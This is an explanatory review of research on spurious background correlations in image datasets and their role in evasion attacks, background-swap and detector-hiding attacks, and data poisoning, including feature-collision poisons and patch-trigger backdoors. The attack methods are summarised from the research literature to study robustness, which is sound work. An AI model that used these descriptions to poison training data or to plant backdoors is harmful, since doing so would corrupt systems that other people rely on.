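# Spurious background correlations in image datasets and their effect on adversarial and poisoning attacks

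## What is a spurious background correlation, and what do evasion and poisoning attacks do?

A spurious background correlation is a pattern in an image dataset where the background of a photograph predicts the label of the object in it, although the background does not determine what the object is. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list) can get most of its training photographs right by responding to grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. This lowers accuracy in ordinary use. It also matters for security, because an attacker can exploit what a classifier has learned (an evasion attack) or tamper with the data it learns from (a poisoning attack).

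*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how the commercial tagging service Clarifai labelled cows against different backgrounds. It tagged a cow on an Alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow at the seaside, none of its top five tags named an animal, and for another, the most specific animal tag was "mammal".

Three photographs are weak evidence, so the same authors also used images from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras fixed in one place, where the background hardly changes between images. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from nine new sites with a broadly similar mix of species. When they cropped each picture to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14%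 and 19.56%, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double. Scenery left inside the rectangular crops may explain some of that gap, but the background cannot be the whole cause, because lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from site to site.

Much larger models have not removed the problem. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name over 800,000 species, at 546 camera sites without training it on any of them. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Further training on a site's own past pictures could reduce accuracy on later ones. Across twenty sites, it cut the average from 75.8% to 53.2%, though a more careful training method raised it to 82.2%. The researchers blame scarce, unbalanced data and shifts over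 time in both species and backgrounds, but they do not isolate the effect of backgrounds.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, is a part or property of an image that makes it a member of its class. A spurious feature, such as the sky behind the bird, is correlated with the label in the dataset but does not make the image a member of the class. The background is everything outside the labelled object, including nearby objects such as a bird feeder as well as the sky.

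*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) expresses the distinction between core and spurious features as a conditional independence, *Y* ⊥ *X*<sub>S</sub> | *X*<sub>C</sub>, where *Y* is the label, *X*<sub>C</sub> the core features and *X*<sub>S</sub> the spurious features. Once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. But they can be very informative to a classifier that has not yet learned the core features, as at the start of training.

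With real photographs, people have to judge by eye which features are spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) showed crowd workers the image regions that most strongly activated a given unit of a network, and asked whether the regions belonged to the main object, to separate objects or to the background. The workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious. The method only works for features with a location in the image, so it can miss a property such as a person's gender.

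A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model has learned to use for its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved. An ordinary test set could not have exposed the shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training set and the spurious feature still works there.

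The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* found that researchers mostly use these terms informally. Geirhos and colleagues apply "shortcut" to the decision rule rather than to the feature behind it.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Waterbirds

Most experiments on backgrounds and attacks use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its backgrounds are whatever appeared in the original photographs.

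The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, and the images are large enough to show the setting in detail.

Waterbirds is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of each kind on its matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set they split each kind evenly between land and water, so that the rare combinations are common enough to measure. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the resulting training counts:

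| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups, the training images that break the correlation.

### Why training picks up the background

Standard training looks for the model parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss over the *n* training images,

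(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where ℓ is a penalty for predicting something other than the label *y*<sub>i</sub> for image *x*<sub>i</sub>. The formula contains images and labels, and nothing that marks which pixels are bird and which are lake. Any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss.

In the Waterbirds training set, a rule that ignores the bird and uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. A model that misclassifies every waterbird pictured on land loses just over one percentage point of average accuracy.

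Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, past 95% accuracy until it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On test images, it scored 97.3% on average (weighted to match the training mix) but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. It had apparently memorised many of the 240 exceptions instead of learning from them what a waterbird looks like. After one pass through the data, it had scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background rule alone would score.

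The usual explanation for why the background seems to come first is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training (repeated small changes to the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss) to settle on simple patterns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 picture, always pairing a zero with an automobile and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to solve the task nearly perfectly, and one network reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. Yet all four networks they trained used only the digit, and shuffling the vehicles among the images did not change the predictions. In a synthetic dataset, the networks relied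 on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than on complex ones that were always right.

Theorists have since worked out conditions under which this happens. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity* (2023) compares the noise-to-signal ratio of the spurious feature, *R*<sub>s</sub>, with that of the core feature, *R*<sub>c</sub>. Early in the training of a two-layer network, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about √2 · *R*<sub>s</sub>/*R*<sub>c</sub>, plus small terms. Blue sky varies little from one photograph to the next, while birds come in many shapes and poses, so the ratio should be small for a typical background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related theorem, also in a simplified setting, that if the spurious feature is simple enough and the correlation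 strong enough, the part of the network that carries the spurious feature grows faster at the start. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces linear classifiers' use of spurious features to two kinds of skew that the correlation creates in the data, geometric and statistical.

Networks do not always learn the easier feature first. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on strings of ±1 in which one function of some positions (the core feature) determined the label and a simpler function of other positions (the spurious feature) agreed with it in a chosen share of cases. For some functions, the networks learned both features at the same time. They learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation stronger, but they mastered it even when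 the two functions agreed 99% of the time. The networks kept the spurious feature even after mastering the core one.

Differences in the supply of data probably explain why this result seems to contradict that of Shah and colleagues, whose networks never used the complex features. Qiu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step, so their networks kept seeing new exceptions and could not memorise them. With a fixed set of images, as in Waterbirds, a network can memorise a few dozen exceptions and keep using the background for all the other images.

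### Evasion attacks and how to measure a change

An evasion attack changes a trained model's input, not the model itself. In the standard version, the attacker adds a small change *δ* to an image *x* and looks for the *δ* that most increases the model's loss, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the perturbation budget. An attacker with access to the model can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, move every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, reduce the total change if it exceeds the budget, and repeat.

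The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the size of a change as one number. For example, an attacker might brighten one pixel of a two-pixel image by 3 units and darken the other by 4.

- The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The l-infinity norm counts only the largest change: 4.

If the attacker changes the first pixel by 4 units instead of 3, the l1 norm rises to 8 and the l2 norm to about 5.7, while the l-infinity norm stays at 4. An attacker with an l-infinity budget who has altered the object can therefore alter the background by the same amount per pixel without increasing the norm. Under an l1 or l2 budget, changing the background leaves less of the budget for the object. A common l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual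 scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, they report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives that answer. The true class and the class the attacker wants form an ordered class pair, because making the model classify a ship as an airplane is a different task from the reverse. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs such an attack throughout training and trains the model on the altered images.

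Some evasion attacks make large changes to an image. Replacing the lake behind a duck with a forest changes many of the pixels by far more than any budget of this kind allows, but a person would still see a duck.

### Three kinds of poisoning attack

A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Web-scraped datasets are vulnerable because nobody can check millions of images by hand. The three kinds of poisoning attack differ in what the attacker must control and what counts as success.

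| Attack | Change before training | Change at test time | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | A small share of the training images | None | How often the chosen test image gets the chosen wrong label |
| Backdoor | A small share of the training images | The attacker adds a trigger to the image | How often images with the trigger get the chosen label |
| Availability | Often the whole training set | None | Fall in accuracy on clean test images |

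Feature collision, a targeted attack from 2018, shows how a few harmless-looking images can do damage. The attacker picks a target image *x*<sub>t</sub>, takes a base image *x*<sub>b</sub> from the class in which the target should end up, and searches for the poison *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *x*<sub>b</sub>‖².

Here *f*(*x*) is a network's internal representation of an image *x*, as a list of numbers. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in that representation, the second keeps it looking like the base image, and *β* sets the balance between them. The attack is called "clean-label" because the poison keeps the base image's label, which a human would call correct. A model that learns to give the poison this label tends to give the target that label too.

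Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, ran this attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They used 50 poisons, a poison budget (the share of the training set that the attacker controls) of 0.1%. The attack succeeded in 92% of 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and base classes, but the rate fell to 51% when the victim used random crops and flips of the training images, a routine step. They also found that some supposedly clean-label attacks distort images beyond recognition, and that the same percentage of poisons can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

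A backdoor is a learned rule by which a certain pattern, the trigger, forces a certain prediction. In one attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created, the attacker alters 500 CIFAR-10 images to make their real content harder to learn from, then stamps a 3-by-3-pixel patch into the corner of each. The patch becomes the easiest way to predict the label, so the model learns this planted spurious feature as a shortcut. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker needs access to both the training data and the image that the model will later classify.

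Availability attacks aim to lower a model's accuracy in general, with no chosen image and no trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses "indiscriminate" and "availability" poisoning as synonyms, whereas *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) keeps "availability" for attacks that subtly alter existing training images and "indiscriminate" for those that may add new images or make unrestricted changes. *Beyond Full Poisoning* also says that earlier availability attacks assumed the attacker could alter every training image, a level of control that *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) considers hypothetical in real systems. Targeted and backdoor attacks generally require poisoning a smaller share of the data, according to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), and they are harder to notice because the model can still score well on ordinary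 test images.

### Which features, and between which classes?

Evasion attacks exploit features that the model already uses, while poisoning attacks exploit features that it can be trained to use. For both, the question is which features an attacker can exploit most effectively, and whether these include backgrounds, which are easy to learn.

Whether a background correlation is useful to a classifier also depends on which classes it has to tell apart. A single background can go with several labels, and the formal definition of a spurious correlation in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, allows for this. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes an ImageNet classifier that labelled bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. Feeders can appear with both animals, but they appear more often with hummingbirds, and the classifier gave the feeder more weight than the bee. If feeders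 had been equally common in both classes, they would not have helped the classifier tell the two animals apart. An attacker can swap backgrounds that differ between two classes. A shared background might also help an attacker, for instance by reducing the distance a poisoned image has to move, but this hypothesis needs testing.

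## How far do classifiers depend on backgrounds, and can a changed background alone fool them?

Swapping an image's background can fool a classifier only if its predictions depend partly on the background. To measure this dependence, researchers keep the object fixed, change the background and count how many predictions change. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this for ImageNet, and later studies have repeated it with better image-editing tools and newer models.

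### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a dataset that merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They chose broad classes because too few ImageNet photographs have bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators draw around objects, to support finer ones.

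They then made seven altered versions of the photographs, separating each object from the background along either its bounding box or its outline, which they traced with a standard algorithm.

| Version | Object | Background | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ordinary accuracy |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background alone, with the size of the object still visible |
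| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of the background | Unchanged | Background alone, with the size better hidden |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background plus the object's outline |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Object alone |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class | The effect of cutting and pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | Object with an uninformative background |
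| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list | Object with a background that always points to a wrong class |

The pasted backgrounds come from Only-BG-T, so they no longer contain their original objects. If the background from an insect photo makes a network predict "insect", the cause is the leaves or soil, not a leftover insect.

Backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on each of the three versions without an object and tested them on unaltered photographs. The networks scored between 42% and 49%, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this may come from the size of the removed rectangle, since some objects fill more of the frame than others. But a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, and one trained on random backgrounds scored about 15%,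 so size cannot account for most of the result.

A network trained on backgrounds alone has nothing else to use, so the researchers also tested how far an ordinary network depends on backgrounds. They trained one ResNet-50 on the original photographs and another on IN-9L, a set about four times as large that includes the photographs without bounding boxes. They trained a third on Mixed-Rand. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

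| Test images | Trained on Original | Trained on IN-9L | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Mixed-Next | 48.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Only-BG-T | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |
| Background gap | 20.2 | 14.3 | −0.2 |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scenery, but both versions contain pasted images, so the subtraction cancels the effect. That effect is large, since the network trained on the original photographs lost 12 points of accuracy when it saw the same objects on other backgrounds of the right class. It lost another 20 when the backgrounds came from random classes.

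The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across five network designs trained on IN-9L, and from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The ImageNet gaps may be smaller because many of its 1,000 classes share a setting. A network cannot use a lawn to tell two breeds of dog apart, so it has to learn about the dog. Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the same photographs either nine labels or 144. The finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. In a separate test, adding more training images of the same classes hardly changed the gap, and the researchers did not explain why it was smaller for ImageNet. The finer labels may have had little effect because the background still helps with the broad part of the task. A network can use the lawn to rule out fish and the dog's ears to choose the breed.

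### How many images need their background?

For each test image, Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions for the whole photograph, the object on a random background and the background alone. On about 35% of the images, the network trained on the original photographs classified the whole photograph correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. They describe these images as requiring their background.

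The true share is probably lower than 35%. This network also lost 12 points from cutting and pasting alone, so some of those predictions may have failed because of the editing. Others may have failed because the new background misled the network, not because the original was gone. Conversely, a photograph's own background misled the network about an object it could otherwise recognise in only about 3% of predictions, so the background in ordinary photographs helps far more often than it harms.

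Training on Mixed-Rand almost completely removed the dependence on backgrounds. The network scored between 71% and 75% on every version that contained the object, whatever surrounded it, and close to chance on backgrounds alone. None of the other methods the researchers tried closed the gap. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%, but a network trained on Mixed-Same, where the pasted backgrounds still matched the class, scored only 75.0% on them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on crudely edited images, and only about two points from no longer using the background.

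### Choosing the worst background

The background gap averages over randomly drawn backgrounds, but an attacker can choose the background. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made the network predict the background's class. By comparison, the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L misclassified 24% of Mixed-Rand images and 10% of Mixed-Same images.

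Some backgrounds can fool a network on many different objects. The researchers measured how often each insect background made the same kind of network label a non-insect object as an insect. Most did so rarely, but a few did so often, and the most effective one succeeded with 52% of the objects. All the insect backgrounds together could fool the network on 66.55% of the objects, so an attacker who knew the best one could achieve most of that success without searching again for each new image. Other classes gave similar results. The researchers report these rates only by the class the attacker wants, not by the object's true class, so the rates do not show whether an insect background works better on a bird than on a vehicle.

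Unlike an attacker who adds a small perturbation to an image, this attacker leaves the object's pixels unchanged but can completely change everything else. The attacker also does not need to compute how each pixel affects the model's loss. A collection of photographs and some way of testing them on the model, or on a similar one, would be enough. Someone with a camera could do much the same by photographing the object in different places.

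The 87.5% figure warrants some caution. It counts the attacker's best result across many backgrounds, so it would rise with a larger collection, and it comes from cut-and-paste images with nine broad classes. But unlike a small perturbation, the attack shows that an attacker can exploit a correlation the network learned from its training data, because the backgrounds are ordinary scenery and the network wrongly names the class that usually appears in them.

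### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can now replace a background without visible seams. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used one model to trace the object, another to caption the photograph, and a third to paint a new background around the untouched object. They could request the new background in words, for example a red or richly textured one. In the adversarial version, they adjusted the generator's inputs to maximize the loss of a chosen classifier, a ResNet-50. They set no norm limit on the change to the background.

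The study tested seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from 500 classes. It also tested two newer kinds of model, CLIP and EVA-CLIP. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images with accompanying text, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To use it as a classifier, a person writes a short description of each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose description scores highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task itself. EVA-CLIP is a family of similar models with a training procedure designed to be more stable at large scale. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

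| Background | Seven ImageNet classifiers | Seven CLIP models | Seven EVA-CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7 | 77.4 | 91.7 |
| Generated from the class name | 94.7 | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Generated from a description of the photograph | 91.1 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| Worst of several colours | 83.4 | 59.1 | 80.6 |
| Worst of several textures | 81.6 | 58.9 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial | 21.7 | 32.9 | 64.2 |

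The first row favours the seven ImageNet classifiers because Malik and colleagues started from photographs that those classifiers tended to classify correctly. The adversarial backgrounds in the last row were optimized against ResNet-50, which favours the CLIP and EVA-CLIP models. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 2%, while the other six ImageNet classifiers kept between 14% and 32%. Backgrounds tuned to a CLIP model would presumably reduce its accuracy further. The rise in CLIP's accuracy with backgrounds generated from the class name may also be an artefact, because the generator itself uses CLIP to interpret its instructions, as the researchers point out.

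Two results in the table are hard to explain by a correlation between scenery and class. A plain coloured background does not belong to any class, yet the worst colour lowered the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by 14 points. Some of that loss may come from the missing scenery and some from the unfamiliar look of the image. An optimised background can contain patterns that appear in no photograph. It fools the classifier because the classifier responds to pixels outside the object, but it need not exploit anything that the training photographs had in common. The insect backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues are better evidence that classifiers rely on correlations in the training photographs, even though they fool the classifier on fewer objects.

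The same ambiguity affects experiments with noise. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to regions that people had judged to be spurious. On images of loggerhead sea turtles, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell 74 points from 97%. Accuracy fell 54 points for a CLIP model, 35 for EfficientNet-B7, and 31 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On three-toed sloths, ResNet-50 lost 65 points. These are examples the researchers picked out, not averages, and noise may disturb a network's processing in general as well as hide the water around a turtle.

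Edited images can also overstate the effect of the background if the editing damages the object. Malik and colleagues compared their images with those from LANCE, an earlier method that edits photographs by changing a written description. LANCE cut the average accuracy of the seven ImageNet classifiers to 85.4%, partly because it distorted the objects. Accuracy on the LANCE images was still well below that on the originals when the backgrounds were masked out.

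Training on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, a method meant to direct a network towards the foreground, did not help two transformers that Malik and colleagues tested. Their average accuracy fell from 89% to 59% on textured backgrounds, and from 88% to 13% on adversarial ones. DINOv2 models, which were first trained without labels on a large curated collection of images, did better. Malik and colleagues suggest that this collection may be part of the reason.

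### Hiding objects from detectors

An object detector must locate objects as well as classify them, which could make it less dependent on the background. When Malik and colleagues tested a detector called Mask R-CNN, its average precision (a combined score for finding and naming objects) fell from 58.0 with original backgrounds to 45.8 with textured ones and 37.1 with adversarial ones. Textured backgrounds reduced its score by about a fifth, slightly more than the drop of about a sixth in the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy. Its relative loss on adversarial backgrounds was much smaller than theirs, but those backgrounds had again been made to fool a classifier rather than a detector.

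In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) optimised a single background pattern to hide any object in front of it from object detectors. They replaced the real background with this pattern in photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and left the labelled objects untouched. The most affected detector was YOLOv5x, whose mean average precision fell from 0.689 to 0.261 with a pattern made for that detector.

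Replacing the background with random noise reduced the score of YOLOv5x to 0.593. Patterns that Lian and colleagues had made for the other 18 detectors reduced it to between 0.479 and 0.565. These borrowed patterns did only somewhat better than noise, although Lian and colleagues say that the attack transfers well between detectors. Many of the objects that were still detected were among other objects, such as people inside a bus. That makes sense, because the attacker leaves all the objects unchanged and so has little room around each one.

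The researchers then displayed the tuned patterns on an LED screen and filmed real objects in front of it. With a detection threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5 found a bottle in none of the frames, a person in 1.6% and a car in 4.5%. Random noise on the screen also hid objects from some detectors. With noise, Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 43% of frames, down from 100%, but a detector with a Swin Transformer was almost unaffected and found it in 99%. In these tests, the tuned patterns were often much more effective than noise, even on detectors they were not made for.

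The attack was far less successful in a simulation, where Lian and colleagues could control the lighting, distance and viewing angle. They placed a car in front of the pattern, rotated it through 360 degrees and ran ten detectors on the frames. YOLOv3 never detected the car. The other nine detected it in at least 80% of the frames, and three of those detected it in every frame. YOLOv3 detected a simulated person in only 5% of the frames and a small version of YOLOv5 in 62%, while the other eight did so in more than 90%. The strong results with the screen may therefore depend on the detector and the scene more than the paper's title suggests.

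Background attacks are attractive in aerial photography because someone who cannot alter an aircraft might still be able to put something on the ground next to it. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ranked detectors under several attacks on aerial images, including one that places a patch outside the target and one that alters the background. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 came first and second on clean images, but neither was among the top five under either of these attacks. Faster R-CNN, which was not in the top five on clean images, came first against patches outside the target and second against the background attack. The ranking assumes an attacker with full access to each detector, so it is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle patterns borrowed from another model.

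### Small and off-centre objects

How much a background matters depends on how much of the image it fills. In ImageNet, the object is usually near the centre of the image and takes up about half of it on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to test other sizes and positions. They cut out objects along their bounding boxes and filled the holes with generated scenery. They then pasted each object at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either its own background or one from another class.

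The table gives accuracy (%) for centred objects that fill a quarter or a sixteenth of the picture. The transformer in the last row is a CLIP model further trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | Quarter of the picture: own background | Quarter: other background | Sixteenth: own background | Sixteenth: other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 46.6 | 38.6 | 8.7 |
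| ResNet-50 with more varied training images | 80.3 | 72.9 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 13.2 |
| Vision transformer from CLIP | 81.9 | 71.3 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 7.2 |

A new background lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 19 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture, and by 30 points when it filled a sixteenth. Size had a much stronger effect than position, and small objects were hard to classify even on their own backgrounds. On a new background, moving a large object into the corner left the standard ResNet-50's accuracy at 46.6%, but the accuracy of the version trained on more varied images fell from 45.1% to 36.4%.

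These losses are not directly comparable with the background gap on ImageNet-9. The models here choose among 1,000 classes instead of nine, and the baseline images keep the object's own background, whereas the ImageNet-9 baseline uses a background from another image of the same class. The rectangular cut-outs also include some of the original background, which may help the models when the object is placed on a new one. Still, the results suggest that tests with large, central objects understate how easily a background can mislead a model. For an attacker, making the object smaller in the frame may be as useful as finding a better background.

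Fatima and colleagues also measured which classes a model could recognise with the object removed. The ten they selected as most recognisable include snorkel, bobsled, gondola, volleyball and geyser. The ten they selected as least recognisable are nine dog breeds and the box turtle. This fits the distinction between shared and differing backgrounds. A bobsled has a setting of its own, while a Chihuahua and a Shih-Tzu probably appear in the same rooms and gardens, which are hard to tell apart without the dog. When they pasted the dogs and turtles onto scenes such as bobsled runs and canoe trips, accuracy was far lower than on randomly chosen backgrounds.

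### CLIP and multimodal language models

CLIP was trained on far more images than an ImageNet classifier and without a fixed list of labels, but the evidence is mixed on whether it depends less on backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on images that contain a misleading clue for an ImageNet class but not the object itself. The CLIP models distinguished these images from real members of the class better than linear classifiers did, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. The CLIP models had more trouble with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text that appeared in the image.

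Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that most existing tests favour CLIP because their designers looked for the spurious features of ImageNet-trained models. Their own dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals in common settings and in plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models did notably worse in the unusual settings, whatever their architecture and training data, while the change had limited effect on ImageNet-trained models. The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes the ImageNet models as more robust.

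But CounterAnimal may be as unfair to CLIP as earlier tests were to ImageNet models, because it contains backgrounds that CLIP models have learned to use. The safest reading is that each kind of model has learned correlations from its own training data, and that a test built around one kind's mistakes will make the other look good. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective adds no protection against spurious features, although larger models and better training data still helped.

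Fatima and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that training data affects a model's use of spurious features more than the training method does. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models, found that models tend to lose accuracy on the same classes when the usual spurious cues are missing (the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69). It also found that CLIP lost much of its advantage when these cues were missing if researchers added a final classification layer trained on ImageNet. A developer checking whether a model is safe from background swaps therefore has to look at individual classes as well as the model.

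Two papers report very different results for CLIP on Waterbirds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), an OpenAI CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of the same birds on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reported 31.5% for CLIP on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and 60.0% on average. Different versions of CLIP or different class descriptions may explain the gap, but a single zero-shot score is weak evidence about CLIP models in general.

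The 2026 paper also tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a language model that accepts images as well as text, and SAM 3, a model that finds objects matching a written description. SAM 3 scored 38.0% on its worst combination. Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% on its worst and 86.5% on average when told to ignore the background, and the researchers report that it did much worse without that instruction. Even with the instruction, its worst score was slightly below the 74.9% of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the biased Waterbirds data.

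Poor worst-group results do not all come from the background. None of the three zero-shot models had trained on Waterbirds, and some of their mistakes may come from difficulty identifying bird species. A score below 50% in a choice between two labels points to a systematic error, but either reliance on the background or a general bias toward one label would produce it. The same doubt applies to a result in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), where CLIP had to choose between "crab" and "spider" and correctly labelled only 42% of the spiders pictured on a beach. The comparison of the same birds in two settings is more informative because the species, and so the difficulty of identifying it, stays the same.

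The ranking of CLIP and Qwen3-VL reverses on Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as snow and jungle. Across its six tasks, worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% for CLIP and from 72.8% to 85.7% for Qwen3-VL. On three of the tasks, CLIP beat every classifier that the researchers had specially trained. They attribute this to the training data of such models, which includes many dogs and has no strong link between breed and setting. If they are right, CLIP did well because these breeds appear against similar backgrounds in its training data, not because it ignores backgrounds in general.

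Researchers have begun to look for background information inside these models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks the last four layers of a large CLIP model into 4,096 components and describes each in a few words. A language model then rates how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers switch off the high-rated components to try to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds.

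### Do more accurate models cope better?

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models were also more accurate on every altered version of ImageNet-9, including the images with no object, so they were better at using backgrounds too. But their accuracy rose faster on Mixed-Rand than on backgrounds alone, and the background gap tended to shrink, which means that backgrounds misled them less when the object was present. This is often summarised as "more accurate models depend less on backgrounds", which leaves out their improved ability to classify from the background alone.

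The trend was loose even in 2020, with ImageNet accuracy accounting for only part of the gap. Among the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate (67.9%) had the largest gap, 13.6 points, and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8 points. But ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 had gaps of 6.0 and 11.9 points, despite nearly the same accuracy (77.6% and 77.2%).

Later comparisons of small and large models of the same design mostly agree with Xiao and colleagues. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the smallest vision transformer kept 64.7% accuracy on textured backgrounds and the next size up kept 80.4%. ResNet-50 kept 85.5%, and the deeper ResNet-152 kept 90.1%. Among the first three models that Fatima and colleagues tested, the most accurate, a ConvNeXt, also did best at every object size and position. They suggest this is because it was trained on heavily varied images.

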